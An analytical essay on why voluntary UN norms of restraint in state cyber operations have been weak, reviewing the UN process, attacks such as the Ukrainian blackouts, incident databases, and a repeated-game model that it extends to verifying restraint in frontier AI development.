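# Why norms of restraint in cyberspace are weak, and whether AI development shares the causes

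## What the United Nations agreed about state cyber operations

Cyber norms are shared expectations about how states should treat one another when using computers and networks. Diplomats have discussed them at the United Nations since 1998. In 2015, experts from twenty governments recommended eleven such norms, and the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by them. The norms are voluntary, and states have continued to hack each other, sometimes in ways the norms discourage. That record is relevant to a newer proposal that states hold back from developing the most powerful AI systems, because a rival's AI programme, like its hacking, may be hard to observe from outside.

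A state cyber operation is an action in which a government, or someone working for it, enters, alters or disrupts a computer system without the owner's permission. In espionage, the intruder copies information and leaves the system running. In disruption, the intruder stops the system from working or breaks something. Stuxnet, a program that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plants. In pre-positioning, which falls between the two, the intruder enters a system such as the control network of an electricity grid and does nothing there, but keeps the access for a future crisis. When the break-in happens, a defender may be unable to tell pre-positioning from espionage because the technical steps are largely the same. None of the eleven norms mentions espionage or pre-positioning by name.

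### From a Russian resolution to a permanent forum

Russia started the UN discussions in 1998, when it brought a resolution to the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security warning that information technology could endanger the security of states. Some years later this led to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small panel of officials from selected states who advise the Secretary-General and can issue a report only if all of them agree. The first GGE met in 2004 and 2005 but issued no report. Its members disagreed about how to describe the military use of these technologies, and about whether "information security" should cover only machines and networks or also the content that passes through them, a dispute that has never fully ended.

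Later groups did better. In 2010 fifteen experts recommended that states discuss norms for their own conduct. In 2013 the next group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to cyberspace, but did not settle how. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) set out the eleven norms. The twenty states behind it included the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel. The report also recommended confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as naming officials to call in an emergency, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting what states can do. The G20, the club of large economies, endorsed the result. The political scientist Joseph Nye pointed out in The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict* (2017) that few UN expert groups get that far.

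By Nye's account, the next group, which had 25 members, generally agreed on confidence-building and on helping weaker states. But the United States and like-minded governments also wanted to state explicitly that the laws of armed conflict, including the right of self-defence, apply in cyberspace. China, Russia and their allies were reluctant, and preferred to discuss preventing cyber conflict rather than rules for fighting one. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also getting worse, and the group broke up without a report shortly before Nye wrote.

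The process split in two in 2018, when the General Assembly approved both a Russian-sponsored Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), in which any member state could take part, and an American-sponsored sixth GGE with 25 members. The two groups covered much the same ground. Both reached consensus in 2021, the OEWG in March and the GGE in May, and both reaffirmed the eleven norms. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) also explains what each norm involves. A second OEWG followed, and on 11 July 2025 it adopted by consensus the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which included the plan for a single permanent successor, the Global Mechanism.

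This body has two working groups, one on specific security challenges and one on building up states' capacities. It meets for two weeks a year, and a review conference closes each five-year cycle. At its organisational session in March 2026, the most contested question was who would appoint the working groups' leaders, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The first substantive plenary followed on 20–24 July 2026 under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a meeting summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that delegations discussed threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and capacity-building in turn. López had chosen Australia and Egypt to lead one working group and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the other. Some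 states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, argued that the members should have elected the leaders or approved them by explicit consensus. Delegations also disagreed over objections that had kept some outside organisations from taking part. The working groups are scheduled to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026, according to the calendar of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

### The eleven norms

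All eleven stand in paragraph 13 of the 2015 United Nations report, under the letters (a) to (k). UN documents speak of "ICTs", information and communications technologies, where most people would say "cyber". Put in plainer words and sorted by subject, the norms are these:

| Subject | Paragraph | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on others | 13(f) | Not damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public |
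| | 13(k) | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, nor use their own teams for malicious activity abroad |
| Own territory | 13(c) | Not knowingly let anyone use it for internationally wrongful cyber acts |
| Reacting to incidents | 13(b) | Consider all relevant information, including how hard attribution is |
| Cooperation | 13(a) | Work together on stability and on preventing harmful practices |
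| | 13(d) | Exchange information and prosecute criminal and terrorist use |
| | 13(h) | Answer appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| Own systems and products | 13(g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| | 13(i) | Keep supply chains sound and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| | 13(j) | Encourage the reporting of software vulnerabilities and share remedies |
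| Human rights | 13(e) | Respect UN resolutions on privacy and free expression online |

Restraint means not doing something one could do and would gain from, on the expectation that rivals will hold back too. By this definition, only 13(f) and 13(k) are directly about restraint. A few others require some states to give up an advantage. A state that reports a software flaw under 13(j) gives up the chance to exploit it, and 13(c) is inconvenient for a government that finds it useful to shelter hackers. Much of the rest is what a sensible government would want anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* records that the United States favored both restraint norms.

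People usually mean the norms on critical infrastructure, 13(f) to 13(h), when they say that states agreed not to attack power grids or hospitals. Under the narrower wording of 13(f), a state should not carry out or knowingly support operations that deliberately damage such infrastructure or impair its services to the public, if the activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law". Read literally, the norm covers only acts that international law already forbids, and states disagree about which acts those are. The experts also did not define critical infrastructure. In paragraphs 44 and 45 of the 2021 United Nations report, they left each state to decide what counts as critical on its own territory, and gave health care, energy, water, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections as examples. Copying files from a hospital's network does no damage in the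 sense of 13(f), and neither does dormant access to a power grid's network, at least until someone uses it.

The main text on the use of a state's own territory is 13(c), and paragraph 28(e) is its companion in the experts' section on law. An internationally wrongful act is a breach of international law for which a state bears responsibility. Under 28(e), states "must not" use proxies to commit such acts and "should seek to ensure" that non-state groups do not commit them from their territory. The change of verb is deliberate, because hiring hackers to commit these acts is unlawful, while failing to stop them falls short of an expectation. The 2021 group explained this expectation in paragraphs 29 and 30. A government that learns of a wrongful act passing through its networks, or is notified of one in good faith, should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it, but the group does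 not expect it to monitor everything on its territory.

Paragraphs 13(b) and 28(f) deal with attribution, the work of establishing who is responsible for an act. Under 13(b), states should take care before reaching a conclusion. Under 28(f), the fact that an operation came from a state's territory or equipment "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute it to that state, and anyone who accuses a state of a wrongful act should substantiate the accusation. The 2021 United Nations report repeats both points in paragraph 71(g). In paragraphs 22 to 28 it also lists factors to weigh, such as the technical traces, the scale of the incident and the results of talks between the governments concerned, but it sets no standard of proof. The experts suggested that later UN work might "foster common understandings" on attribution, which probably means they had none.

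### Voluntary, non-binding and without a referee

The norms are formally "recommendations for consideration by States". Paragraph 10 of the 2015 text says that they do not seek to limit or prohibit anything otherwise consistent with international law, and states repeated the sentence ten years later. Breaking a norm is not in itself unlawful, so it gives the victim no legal right to retaliate by means that the law would otherwise forbid. If the same act also breaks binding law, such as the Charter's ban on the use of force, the usual legal consequences follow. The norms do provide a standard for judging a government's conduct. If a government publicly accepts 13(f) and then blacks out a city, others can hold that contradiction against it.

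Every forum described here has worked by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no participant objects. In a GGE, this gave each of the fifteen to twenty-five governments a veto. The OEWG extended the veto to all UN members, and the Global Mechanism keeps the rule, as López confirmed at the March 2026 session, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. Consensus has led Russia, China and the United States to endorse the same norms, which a majority vote could not have achieved. It has also weakened the text, as the last round of drafting showed. El Salvador complained afterwards that negotiators had cut from one paragraph a list of critical sectors, including health, energy and water, that states had agreed to a year earlier. Australia regretted a thinner section on international law. Both complaints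 appear in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), in which the United States also dissociated itself from four paragraphs of the text it had just approved, over references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals.

Outside observers were divided along similar lines. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, called the agreement a significant breakthrough but found it weak on putting the norms into practice. Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation, asked in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) what had been given up to reach consensus.

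Neither the old forums nor the new one has anyone to monitor what states do, judge accusations or enforce norms. Arms control treaties often include agreed procedures for the parties to check one another's compliance, but the cyber framework has none. States can fill in a voluntary survey about their own efforts and use a directory of contact points in emergencies. A voluntary checklist of practical steps exists in draft, and the 2025 United Nations report leaves it to the Global Mechanism to finish. The Security Council could in principle take up a grave cyberattack as a threat to peace, but the United States, Russia and China each have a veto.

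### Norms or a treaty

This arrangement was thin partly by choice, and Russia wanted something stronger on paper from early on. According to Nye, it proposed a UN treaty in 1999 to ban electronic and information weapons, including propaganda, and together with China and other partners it has kept pressing for a broad treaty.

According to Nye, the United States refused because the proposal looked like an effort to limit American capabilities and because nobody could verify it. The United States and Britain also argued early on that the laws of armed conflict already covered cyber operations. These objections reflected the old dispute about content. In 2011, Russia, China and several Central Asian states circulated a code of conduct, revised in 2015, that affirmed each state's right to protect its "information space" from disturbance. Western governments saw this as a licence to censor. America's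 partners have added practical arguments. In the 2025 United Nations compendium, Israel held that states must first agree on how existing law applies and that there is no present need for a new binding instrument. Switzerland wanted states to carry out what they had already agreed before adding to it.

Russia replied, in the same collection, that existing law does not automatically apply to this field and that claims of its sufficiency are "untenable". It cited the UN Convention against Cybercrime as proof that governments can negotiate a universal treaty in this field, and again called for a convention on "international information security". Eleven states, including China and Russia, regretted in a joint statement that the final report favoured implementing voluntary rules over writing binding ones. Cuba objected that applying the law of war to cyberspace amounts to tacit consent to war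 there, and said states should keep the technology for peaceful use. The 2021 experts had already answered that objection in paragraph 71(f), stating that recalling the law of war "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

The two camps were not as clearly divided as this suggests. The Russian and Chinese code of conduct was itself voluntary. The 2021 experts, including the Americans, accepted that binding obligations might follow later "if appropriate". Egypt wanted both more discussion of existing law and a path to a treaty.

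The cybercrime convention is weaker evidence than Russia claimed, because it deals with criminals, whom every government says it wants to catch, and not with governments' own operations. The American point about verification is strong, but it also applies to norms. If nobody can check whether a state has kept a promise, neither putting the promise in a treaty nor leaving it out helps. A binding text would give a victim firmer legal ground, but only after the victim had shown who carried out the operation.

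Each position also suited the state that held it. Nye compares the dispute with early talks on nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed UN control of nuclear energy, and the Soviet Union refused to be locked into second place. The first nuclear arms control agreement, a partial test ban, came only in 1963. In cyberspace the United States was the state that refused, and it had capabilities to lose.

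### What "AI restraint" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and the cyber record bears on them unequally.

Restraint can mean limits on developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce such a model through a training run, a long computation on large numbers of specialised chips. Compute is the amount of computation used, counted in operations, or the chips that supply it. A limit might cap the compute in any one training run, or rule out building systems above some level of ability. This meaning of restraint matters most in what follows.

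It can also mean limits on military uses of AI, such as weapons that select their own targets. A state could accept those limits and still train the largest models it can afford.

Restraint in AI can also mean limits on AI-run hacking. The eleven norms already apply to such hacking, since they concern what a state does to others, whatever tools it uses. The UN forums have discussed AI mainly in this sense. In paragraph 26 of the 2025 United Nations report, states observed that AI models have lowered the barriers to malicious cyber activity. According to UNIDIR, delegations including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier for attackers at the July 2026 plenary. There were also requests to leave the governance of AI itself to other UN bodies.

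Cyber norms mainly restrict the use of a capability, whereas a cap on frontier AI training runs would restrict building one. In 2015 the experts observed that a number of states were developing cyber capabilities for military purposes, but they recommended no norm against it. The cyber record may therefore be good evidence of how well states keep promises when cheating is hard to prove, but weaker evidence of whether they will forgo a capability altogether.

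Defection means doing what a norm or agreement says one should not do, openly or in secret. Explanations of why it is so common in cyberspace usually point to four causes. Others may notice the act too late or not at all (observability). If they do notice, they may be unable to establish who did it (attribution). The threshold for a breach may be so vague that the accused can deny having crossed it. And small breaches are so constant that no single one seems worth a serious response. All four causes assume that states wanted restraint but could not sustain it. A simpler rival explanation is that the governments that signed up to these norms never meant to give up operations they valued, and agreed to wording loose enough to let them continue.

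## How states behaved after the norms were adopted

On 23 December 2015, hackers switched off the power in parts of western Ukraine. They had broken into three regional electricity companies months earlier, stolen staff passwords and studied the control systems. eWeek's *Hackers infiltrated Ukrainian power grid months before cyber attack* (2016) reports that they used those systems that afternoon to disconnect about 27 substations, jammed a call centre with bogus calls, and ran a program that erased much of the companies' data, which slowed the later investigation. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to a joint analysis by E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS ICS, a security training organisation. Kfir's *Analysis of the Ukrainian Outage* (2016) says the outage at one of the three companies lasted about six hours and affected 80,000 customers.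 Staff had to restore supply by hand, and the grid ran under constraints for some time afterwards. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, calls it the first publicly acknowledged attack of its kind on a power grid.

On the same day in New York, the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237, which endorsed the eleven norms. The UN library's entry for the resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (UN General Assembly, 2015), says it was adopted that day without a vote, and a 2016 United Nations report gives the same date. The attackers probably did not choose the day for that reason. More importantly, Russia's expert had agreed to norm 13(f), on not damaging critical infrastructure, in the summer of 2015, when the intruders were probably already inside the Ukrainian networks. In 2020 Britain and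 the United States blamed the attack on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

A second blackout followed on 17 December 2016, when the attackers hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power supply for roughly an hour. They had written a program, which researchers later named Industroyer, that could send commands to circuit breakers automatically. Five months later, C4ISRNET's *Profiles in cyber* (2017) still described the culprits in both blackouts as unknown, though experts suspected Russia or a group called Sandworm. Western governments have since identified Sandworm as a GRU unit.

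The Viasat attack was part of an open war. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers sent a data-erasing program to tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat and used by the Ukrainian armed forces. Modems also failed in other European countries, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept running. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May 2022.

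The Viasat attack is weaker evidence about the norms than the blackouts are. In war an army may lawfully attack its enemy's military communications, so norm 13(f) does not cover such an attack. The lost service in Germany is harder to excuse. All three attacks come from one conflict, which began in 2014, so they mainly show what Russia was willing to do to Ukraine.

Other countries have had similar attacks. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world. In 2021 and 2023 hackers shut down petrol stations across Iran, which blamed Israel, another of the twenty states behind the 2015 norms. In April 2025 Russian-linked hackers opened the water valve of a Norwegian dam for several hours. On 29 December 2025, ten years after the first Ukrainian blackout, attackers tried and failed to disrupt many small power sites in Poland at once.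 Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, attribute the attempt to Sandworm.

### What the incident databases record

Individual attacks cannot show whether state hacking as a whole became rarer. Three public databases try to track it, but they count different things. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, uses the broadest rule. Its *Methodology* requires that an incident breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, was publicly reported, and had a political element, such as a government victim or a suspected state sponsor. Since early 2023, EuRepoC has also included every reported incident against critical infrastructure, whoever was behind it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* covers only publicly known operations whose perpetrators probably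 worked for a state.

The third, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, originated with the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness. It covers only operations between governments that are standing rivals, such as India and Pakistan, and the compilers leave out cases where there is serious doubt about who was responsible. They describe the current version in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking competition in cyberspace*. *The Dynamics of Restraint* (Herrmann, 2023), a master's thesis at Leiden, breaks the data down by year and country.

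The newest EuRepoC figures come from *Cyber Conflict Briefing Q2 2026* (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues, 2026), and the total comes from EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*. The 2022 figure for the Council's tracker comes from Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022* (2023).

| | EuRepoC | Council on Foreign Relations | Dyadic dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
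| Period | Since 2000 | Since 2005 | 2000–2020 |
| Total | 3,416 incidents that began by the end of 2024 | Not stated | 433 incidents |
| Counts over time | 2024: 211 against EU members, 583 elsewhere; 2025: 179 and 480; second quarter of 2026: 162 worldwide | 2019: 76; 2022: 147 | On average 9 a year in 2000–2011 and 36 a year in 2012–2020 |
| Leading suspected sponsors | Iran in the second quarter of 2026, with 13 incidents; usually Russia and China before that | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, together 77% | 2012–2020: Russia 102, China 80, Iran 54, North Korea 45 |

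There is no sign here of a lasting drop after 2015. Herrmann dates the rise among rivals to the years after 2013, before the norms existed, and finds that the higher level lasted until 2020. Chinese theft of American business secrets did seem to fall for a while after the two governments made an agreement in 2015, but that agreement was separate from the UN process.

EuRepoC's counts of cyber operations have fallen recently. Its *Cyber Conflict Briefing* reported 224 operations in the third quarter of 2025 (Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath, 2025), 207 in the fourth (Rottinger, Hemmelskamp and Zettl-Schabath, 2026) and 187 in the first quarter of 2026 (EuRepoC, 2026). The count then fell to 162 in spring 2026. A year of decline that began a decade after the norms were adopted is weak evidence that they restrained states. The decline also coincided with a war during which American authorities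 repeatedly warned of Iranian attacks on industrial control systems.

EuRepoC's totals are a poor measure of what governments do. In the second quarter of 2026, about 44% of the incidents had no attributed perpetrator, a quarter involved ransomware, and Iran's thirteen made up 8% of the total. Incidents against critical infrastructure in EU countries, the subject of 13(f), fell from 115 in 2024 to 87 in 2025, but criminals are behind many of them, so this fall is also a poor measure of government behavior. Rottinger and colleagues found that the share of operations by Russian actors with a disruptive element rose from 55% to 69% over the same period.

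The evidence on severity is more encouraging. Espionage makes up 61% of the incidents between rivals, simple disruption 28%, and more serious damage 10.7%. The compilers rate each incident on a ten-point scale, where ten means mass death. A few incidents up to 2020 reached five or six, and none went higher. Valeriano and Maness argue that governments hold back because they fear retaliation, harm to bystanders and escalation into war. They complained in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (2018) that exaggerated writing about cyber threats draws attention away from measured findings.

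They had first made the argument in 2014, using data that ended in 2011 and already showed low severity. The low severity therefore predates the 2015 norms and cannot be attributed to them.

Herrmann doubts that fear of retaliation was the reason. Operations between rivals quadrupled, and she found no armed or economic retaliation that clearly followed from them, so that fear should have been fading. In her view, governments stick to low-level operations because hacking is most useful for controlling information and disrupting networks. The dataset's makers report that the victim made a concession in only 2.8% of cases, which fits her view, since hacking seems to be a bad way to coerce a rival. If Herrmann is right, much of the apparent restraint is not restraint in the sense used here, because a government gives up nothing by skipping an attack that would not have helped it.

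### What such counts cannot show

All three databases cover only operations that somebody discovered and made public. It took many months to discover the Russian espionage campaign through the software company SolarWinds, and years to discover Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group inside American infrastructure networks. The data for the most recent years are therefore incomplete.

Nobody knows how many incidents go unrecorded. EuRepoC's *Quantifying Cyber Conflict* mentions estimates ranging from thousands to billions a year. Counts for the same region also differ widely. EuRepoC counted 179 incidents for EU members in 2025, while the EU's cybersecurity agency counted 4,875 in the year to June 2025, most of them ideologically motivated, according to EUISS's *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026). The same report says that Ukraine alone recorded more than 5,900 attacks in 2025. The direction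 of the trend also depends on what is counted. EuRepoC's European total fell in 2025, but the *Threat Landscape Report 2025* from CERT-EU, the team that defends the EU's own institutions, identified 174 threat actors working against those institutions and the organisations around them, up from 110 a year earlier.

Reporting has also grown. In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant published a detailed account of a Chinese military hacking unit, and other firms soon found that such reports were good advertising. Some of the rise that Herrmann finds after 2013 probably reflects an increase in published reports. When the Council launched its tracker in 2017, *Tracking state sponsored cyber operations* named 16 suspected sponsor states, and the list now has 34. Some of the added states may have started hacking since then, but others had already been doing so unnoticed. EuRepoC's rules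 for what to include account for another part of the growth. Its *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2024) attributed that year's jump primarily to the decision to include all attacks on critical infrastructure.

The rankings of sponsor states are also biased. The Council warns that its tracker over-reports incidents in countries where people speak English or security firms publish in it. The dyadic data include only seven operations that the United States started against Russia and China in nine years. Herrmann says this cannot be true, because the American military's Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of constant engagement with adversaries in 2018. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea therefore lead among the states whose operations Western firms and governments look for and are willing to name, but their actual share of operations could be much smaller.

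A low count of operations can also have explanations other than restraint. Only 4 of the 34 operations that EuRepoC attributed to China in 2025 hit EU members. Rottinger and colleagues think it possible that China is showing restraint towards the EU. But they also think that many victims of Chinese operations go undisclosed, and they count a campaign against hundreds of organisations as one operation. Hackers who claim to be holding back may also be unable to go further. In June 2026 the Iranian group Handala broke into a Californian water company, published customer data, and announced that it could have cut off the water but had chosen not to. Security experts found no evidence that it had reached the systems that control the supply.

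This evidence doesn't show what governments would have done without the norms. Operations would probably have increased after 2015 anyway, because more governments built hacking units and companies and utilities connected more machines to the internet. The increase alone therefore doesn't show whether the norms had no effect or prevented an increase twice as large.

### Whether the norms changed anything

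Sceptics say that the only governments that follow the norms are those that would have held back anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in 1996. They argued that states mostly keep their treaties because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them, so a high rate of compliance doesn't prove that a treaty has changed anything. Most governments have neither the means nor a reason to black out a neighbour, so complying with 13(f) requires no change in their behaviour. The informative cases are governments that have both. Russia had both in Ukraine, and it attacked the grid twice within about a year and a half of agreeing to the norm.

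Martha Finnemore, a political scientist, and Duncan Hollis, an international lawyer, argued for patience in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016). They treat agreement on a text as only one step in forming a norm. States come to follow the norm gradually, through incentives, persuasion, and the wish to count as a respectable member of a group (socialisation). Meanwhile, the norm gives governments a shared vocabulary for criticising an attacker that accepted it. On this view, a norm survives a breach as long as other states go on treating it as a breach.

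What states say when they accuse others of cyber operations is partial evidence of whether they rely on the norms. At first they said little. Segal and Grigsby's *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* counted 28 newly revealed operations and seven cases of public accusation by states for 2017. The legal scholars Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany studied eleven major operations in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) and found that victim governments were reluctant to put their complaints in legal terms. That finding concerns international law and is only indirect evidence about the voluntary norms, but a government that avoids invoking the law is unlikely to invoke the norms.

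Later accusers did cite the norms. In July 2021 the EU said that hacking from Chinese territory, including attacks on Microsoft's email servers, contradicted norms that all UN members had endorsed, and in 2022 it used similar language about the attack on Viasat. The clearest example came in September 2022, after Iran had disrupted the Albanian government's online services. The White House accused Iran of disregarding the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public, which is norm 13(f), though it did not cite the number. Albania expelled Iran's diplomats. There seems to be no published count of how many accusations mention the norms, so these examples may not be typical.

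Governments still make few accusations of any kind relative to the number of operations. They also seldom make them together, which limits what a shared vocabulary can do. In 2025 EuRepoC recorded 17 political responses by Germany, nine by France, eight by Italy and six by Poland. It found no case in which several countries jointly attributed a specific operation against an EU member. European governments issued no joint statement supporting Norway over its dam.

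The defenders are right that a vocabulary for criticism exists and that some governments have learned to use it. But they have no example of criticism changing what the accused state did next. If Sandworm was behind the Polish attempt, it was still targeting power supplies long after Western governments had named it. The defenders also do not say how long the norms should take to work, so they can always respond to a new breach by saying that it is too soon to judge.

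History offers some support for the view that a norm can take hold even after states break it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, and ten years later Italy, which had ratified it, used gas in Ethiopia. Yet few governments today would admit to breaking that ban. But violations are easier to verify with gas than in cyberspace, because gas leaves casualties whom doctors can examine, and the 1993 convention that outlawed possession of chemical weapons came with inspectors.

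## A worked model of restraint when breaches are hard to prove

Economists studying cartels faced the problem of promises that are hard to check. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm would earn more by secretly producing extra, and the others cannot see its output. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when customers buy less. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how such a cartel can still hold together. The firms settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, and then they restrict output again.

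No firm cheats under this arrangement, and every firm knows that a price below the trigger reflects weak demand. They still punish one another when it happens, because cheating would become profitable if they let a low price pass. Green and Porter thought that the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s fitted this pattern. In their numerical example, which is close to Porter's estimates for that cartel, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

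The model below, in the tradition of Green and Porter, applies the same reasoning to two rival states. Its numbers are invented, so it can show how the causes of weak restraint combine but not how large any of them is in practice.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states can each hack the other's power grid or hold back. Each does best if it hacks while the other holds back, and worst if the roles are reversed. Both prefer mutual restraint to mutual hacking. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the states faced this choice only once, both would hack, because each does better by hacking whatever the other does. If they expect to face it again, they can sometimes maintain restraint without an outside enforcer, because each must weigh the gain from hacking now against the risk of losing the other's restraint later.

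A round of mutual hacking is worth zero to each state, a round of mutual restraint is worth *c*, and a secret breach gives the state that commits it an extra *g* in that round. Each state values a benefit in the next round at a fraction δ of the same benefit now. δ is low for a government that is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. In every round there is a probability *q* of a false alarm, in which one state wrongly believes that the other broke a rule. A false alarm ends cooperation for good.

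If both states keep the rule, each receives *c* now. With probability 1 − *q* the arrangement survives into the next round, where it is worth just as much as before. Its total value *V* is therefore *c* + δ(1 − *q*)*V*, which rearranges to:

V = c / (1 − δ(1 − q))

With *c* = 1, δ = 0.9 and *q* = 0.02, *V* is about 8.5, so the whole future of the arrangement is worth about eight and a half rounds of restraint.

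Now let one state cheat. Its rival responds only if it notices the breach (probability *o*, for observability), then works out who was behind it (*a*, for attribution), and then judges that the act crossed the line (*t*, for threshold). The probability of a response is the product of the three, *D* = *o*·*a*·*t*. A cheater gets *c* + *g* now and keeps the benefits of future restraint with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *D*). A state that complies gets *c* and keeps those benefits with probability 1 − *q*. Cheating does not pay as long as:

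g ≤ δ(1 − q)·D·V

The left side is the temptation to cheat. The right side is the discounted value of the future that the cheater puts at risk, multiplied by the chance of losing it. With the numbers above, restraint holds if the temptation is no more than about 7.47·*D*. If false alarms happen in 10% of rounds instead of 2%, this limit drops to 4.26·*D*.

| *o* | *a* | *t* | *D* | Largest *g* if *q* = 0.02 | Largest *g* if *q* = 0.1 |
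|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 3.37 | 1.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 6.41 | 3.66 |

None of the three probabilities in the first row is very low. The victim notices half of all breaches and traces most of those it notices. But because the probabilities multiply, the cheater gets away with it 85% of the time, and restraint holds only when the temptation to cheat is at most slightly larger than one round's benefit. Fixing one weakness helps less than one might hope. In the third row, both states have excellent sensors and investigators, but half the time they cannot agree that what they found was a breach. That alone nearly halves the largest temptation at which restraint still holds.

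False alarms make the arrangement less worth keeping, though no harder to police, because it now breaks down by mistake after ten rounds on average instead of fifty. This creates a dilemma about standards of proof. If the two states agree to accuse on thinner evidence, *a* and *t* might each rise to 0.8 while *o* stays at 0.5. If *q* rises to 0.1 as a result, restraint survives a temptation of up to 1.36, a little better than the 1.12 in the first row. If *q* rises to 0.15, the figure is 1.04, and the stricter standard would have been better. The UN norms favour strictness, since 13(b) and 28(f) urge care before accusing anyone, which protects the innocent but also makes attribution less likely.

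The model has no separate symbol for the fourth cause, constant small breaches. These breaches lower *t* because no single one seems to warrant a response, and they lower *c* because a restraint is worth less when both sides keep violating it in minor ways. Halving *c* halves every figure in the last two columns.

### When a single breach can win outright

The model so far assumes that a cheater must face the same rival again, with neither much stronger than before. This is a fair assumption for hacking, since a cyber operation rarely forces the victim to concede anything. It might not hold for a secret AI programme that produced a decisive lead, an advantage so large and lasting that rivals could no longer punish the state that held it.

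Most of the literature calls this a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper also explains why such an advantage undermines the logic of repeated games. States usually hold one another to account through later dealings, which works only if they can still penalize each other. They may have no way to penalize a state with a decisive lead.

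To add this to the model, let a breach win a prize *W* outright with probability *w*. After that, punishment has no force. With probability 1 − *w* the breach does not win, and the game goes on as before. Restraint now requires:

g + wW ≤ δ(1 − q)·V·[1 − (1 − w)(1 − D)]

The left side now includes the expected prize as well as the ordinary gain. The term in square brackets is the chance that restraint ends, either because the cheater has won or because the rival has responded.

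Suppose monitoring is very good, with *D* = 0.9, and let *w* = 0.2 and *W* = 50. The prize is then worth about six times as much as keeping the agreement forever, which is modest for something like lasting dominance over all rivals. The left side is at least 10, even if the ordinary gain *g* is zero, and the right side is about 6.9, so restraint fails even though the rival catches nine breaches in ten. Catching every breach would raise the right side only to 7.47, which is still too low. A cheater can lose at most the future value of the agreement, and here the gamble is worth more than that.

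### Catching a breach in time

A monitoring system can still help, but it has to detect breaches early. The cheater's chance of winning before anyone stops it, *w*, falls if a rival finds the programme half-built. With *g* at 1 and *D* and *W* unchanged, restraint holds once *w* falls below about 0.12. Early detection can make up for many misses. Restraint failed with the monitor that caught nine in ten breaches but caught them late. It holds with a monitor that catches only half of all breaches but catches them early enough to bring *w* down to 0.05, because the left side is then 3.5 and the right side 3.9.

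Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes the same point about AI training runs. Inspectors who discover a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model have "information, not a warning". *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a hopeful conclusion about devices built into AI chips to check how owners use them. If the paper is right that these checks could run almost in real time, a cheater would have perhaps hours to finish its decisive move, and few breaches would be worth attempting.

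Two formal models from autumn 2026 reach similar results in different ways. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can each race at full speed or develop only as fast as safety research allows. In one version, each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a delay. If safety research allows half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for a year comes out half a year ahead. Its rival can then race too, but both have the same top speed, so the gap never closes. Fudenberg and Koh find that for a middle range of danger, mutual restraint is stable only if the delay is below a limit. If the danger is great enough, firms hold back however long the delay, because racing is too risky.

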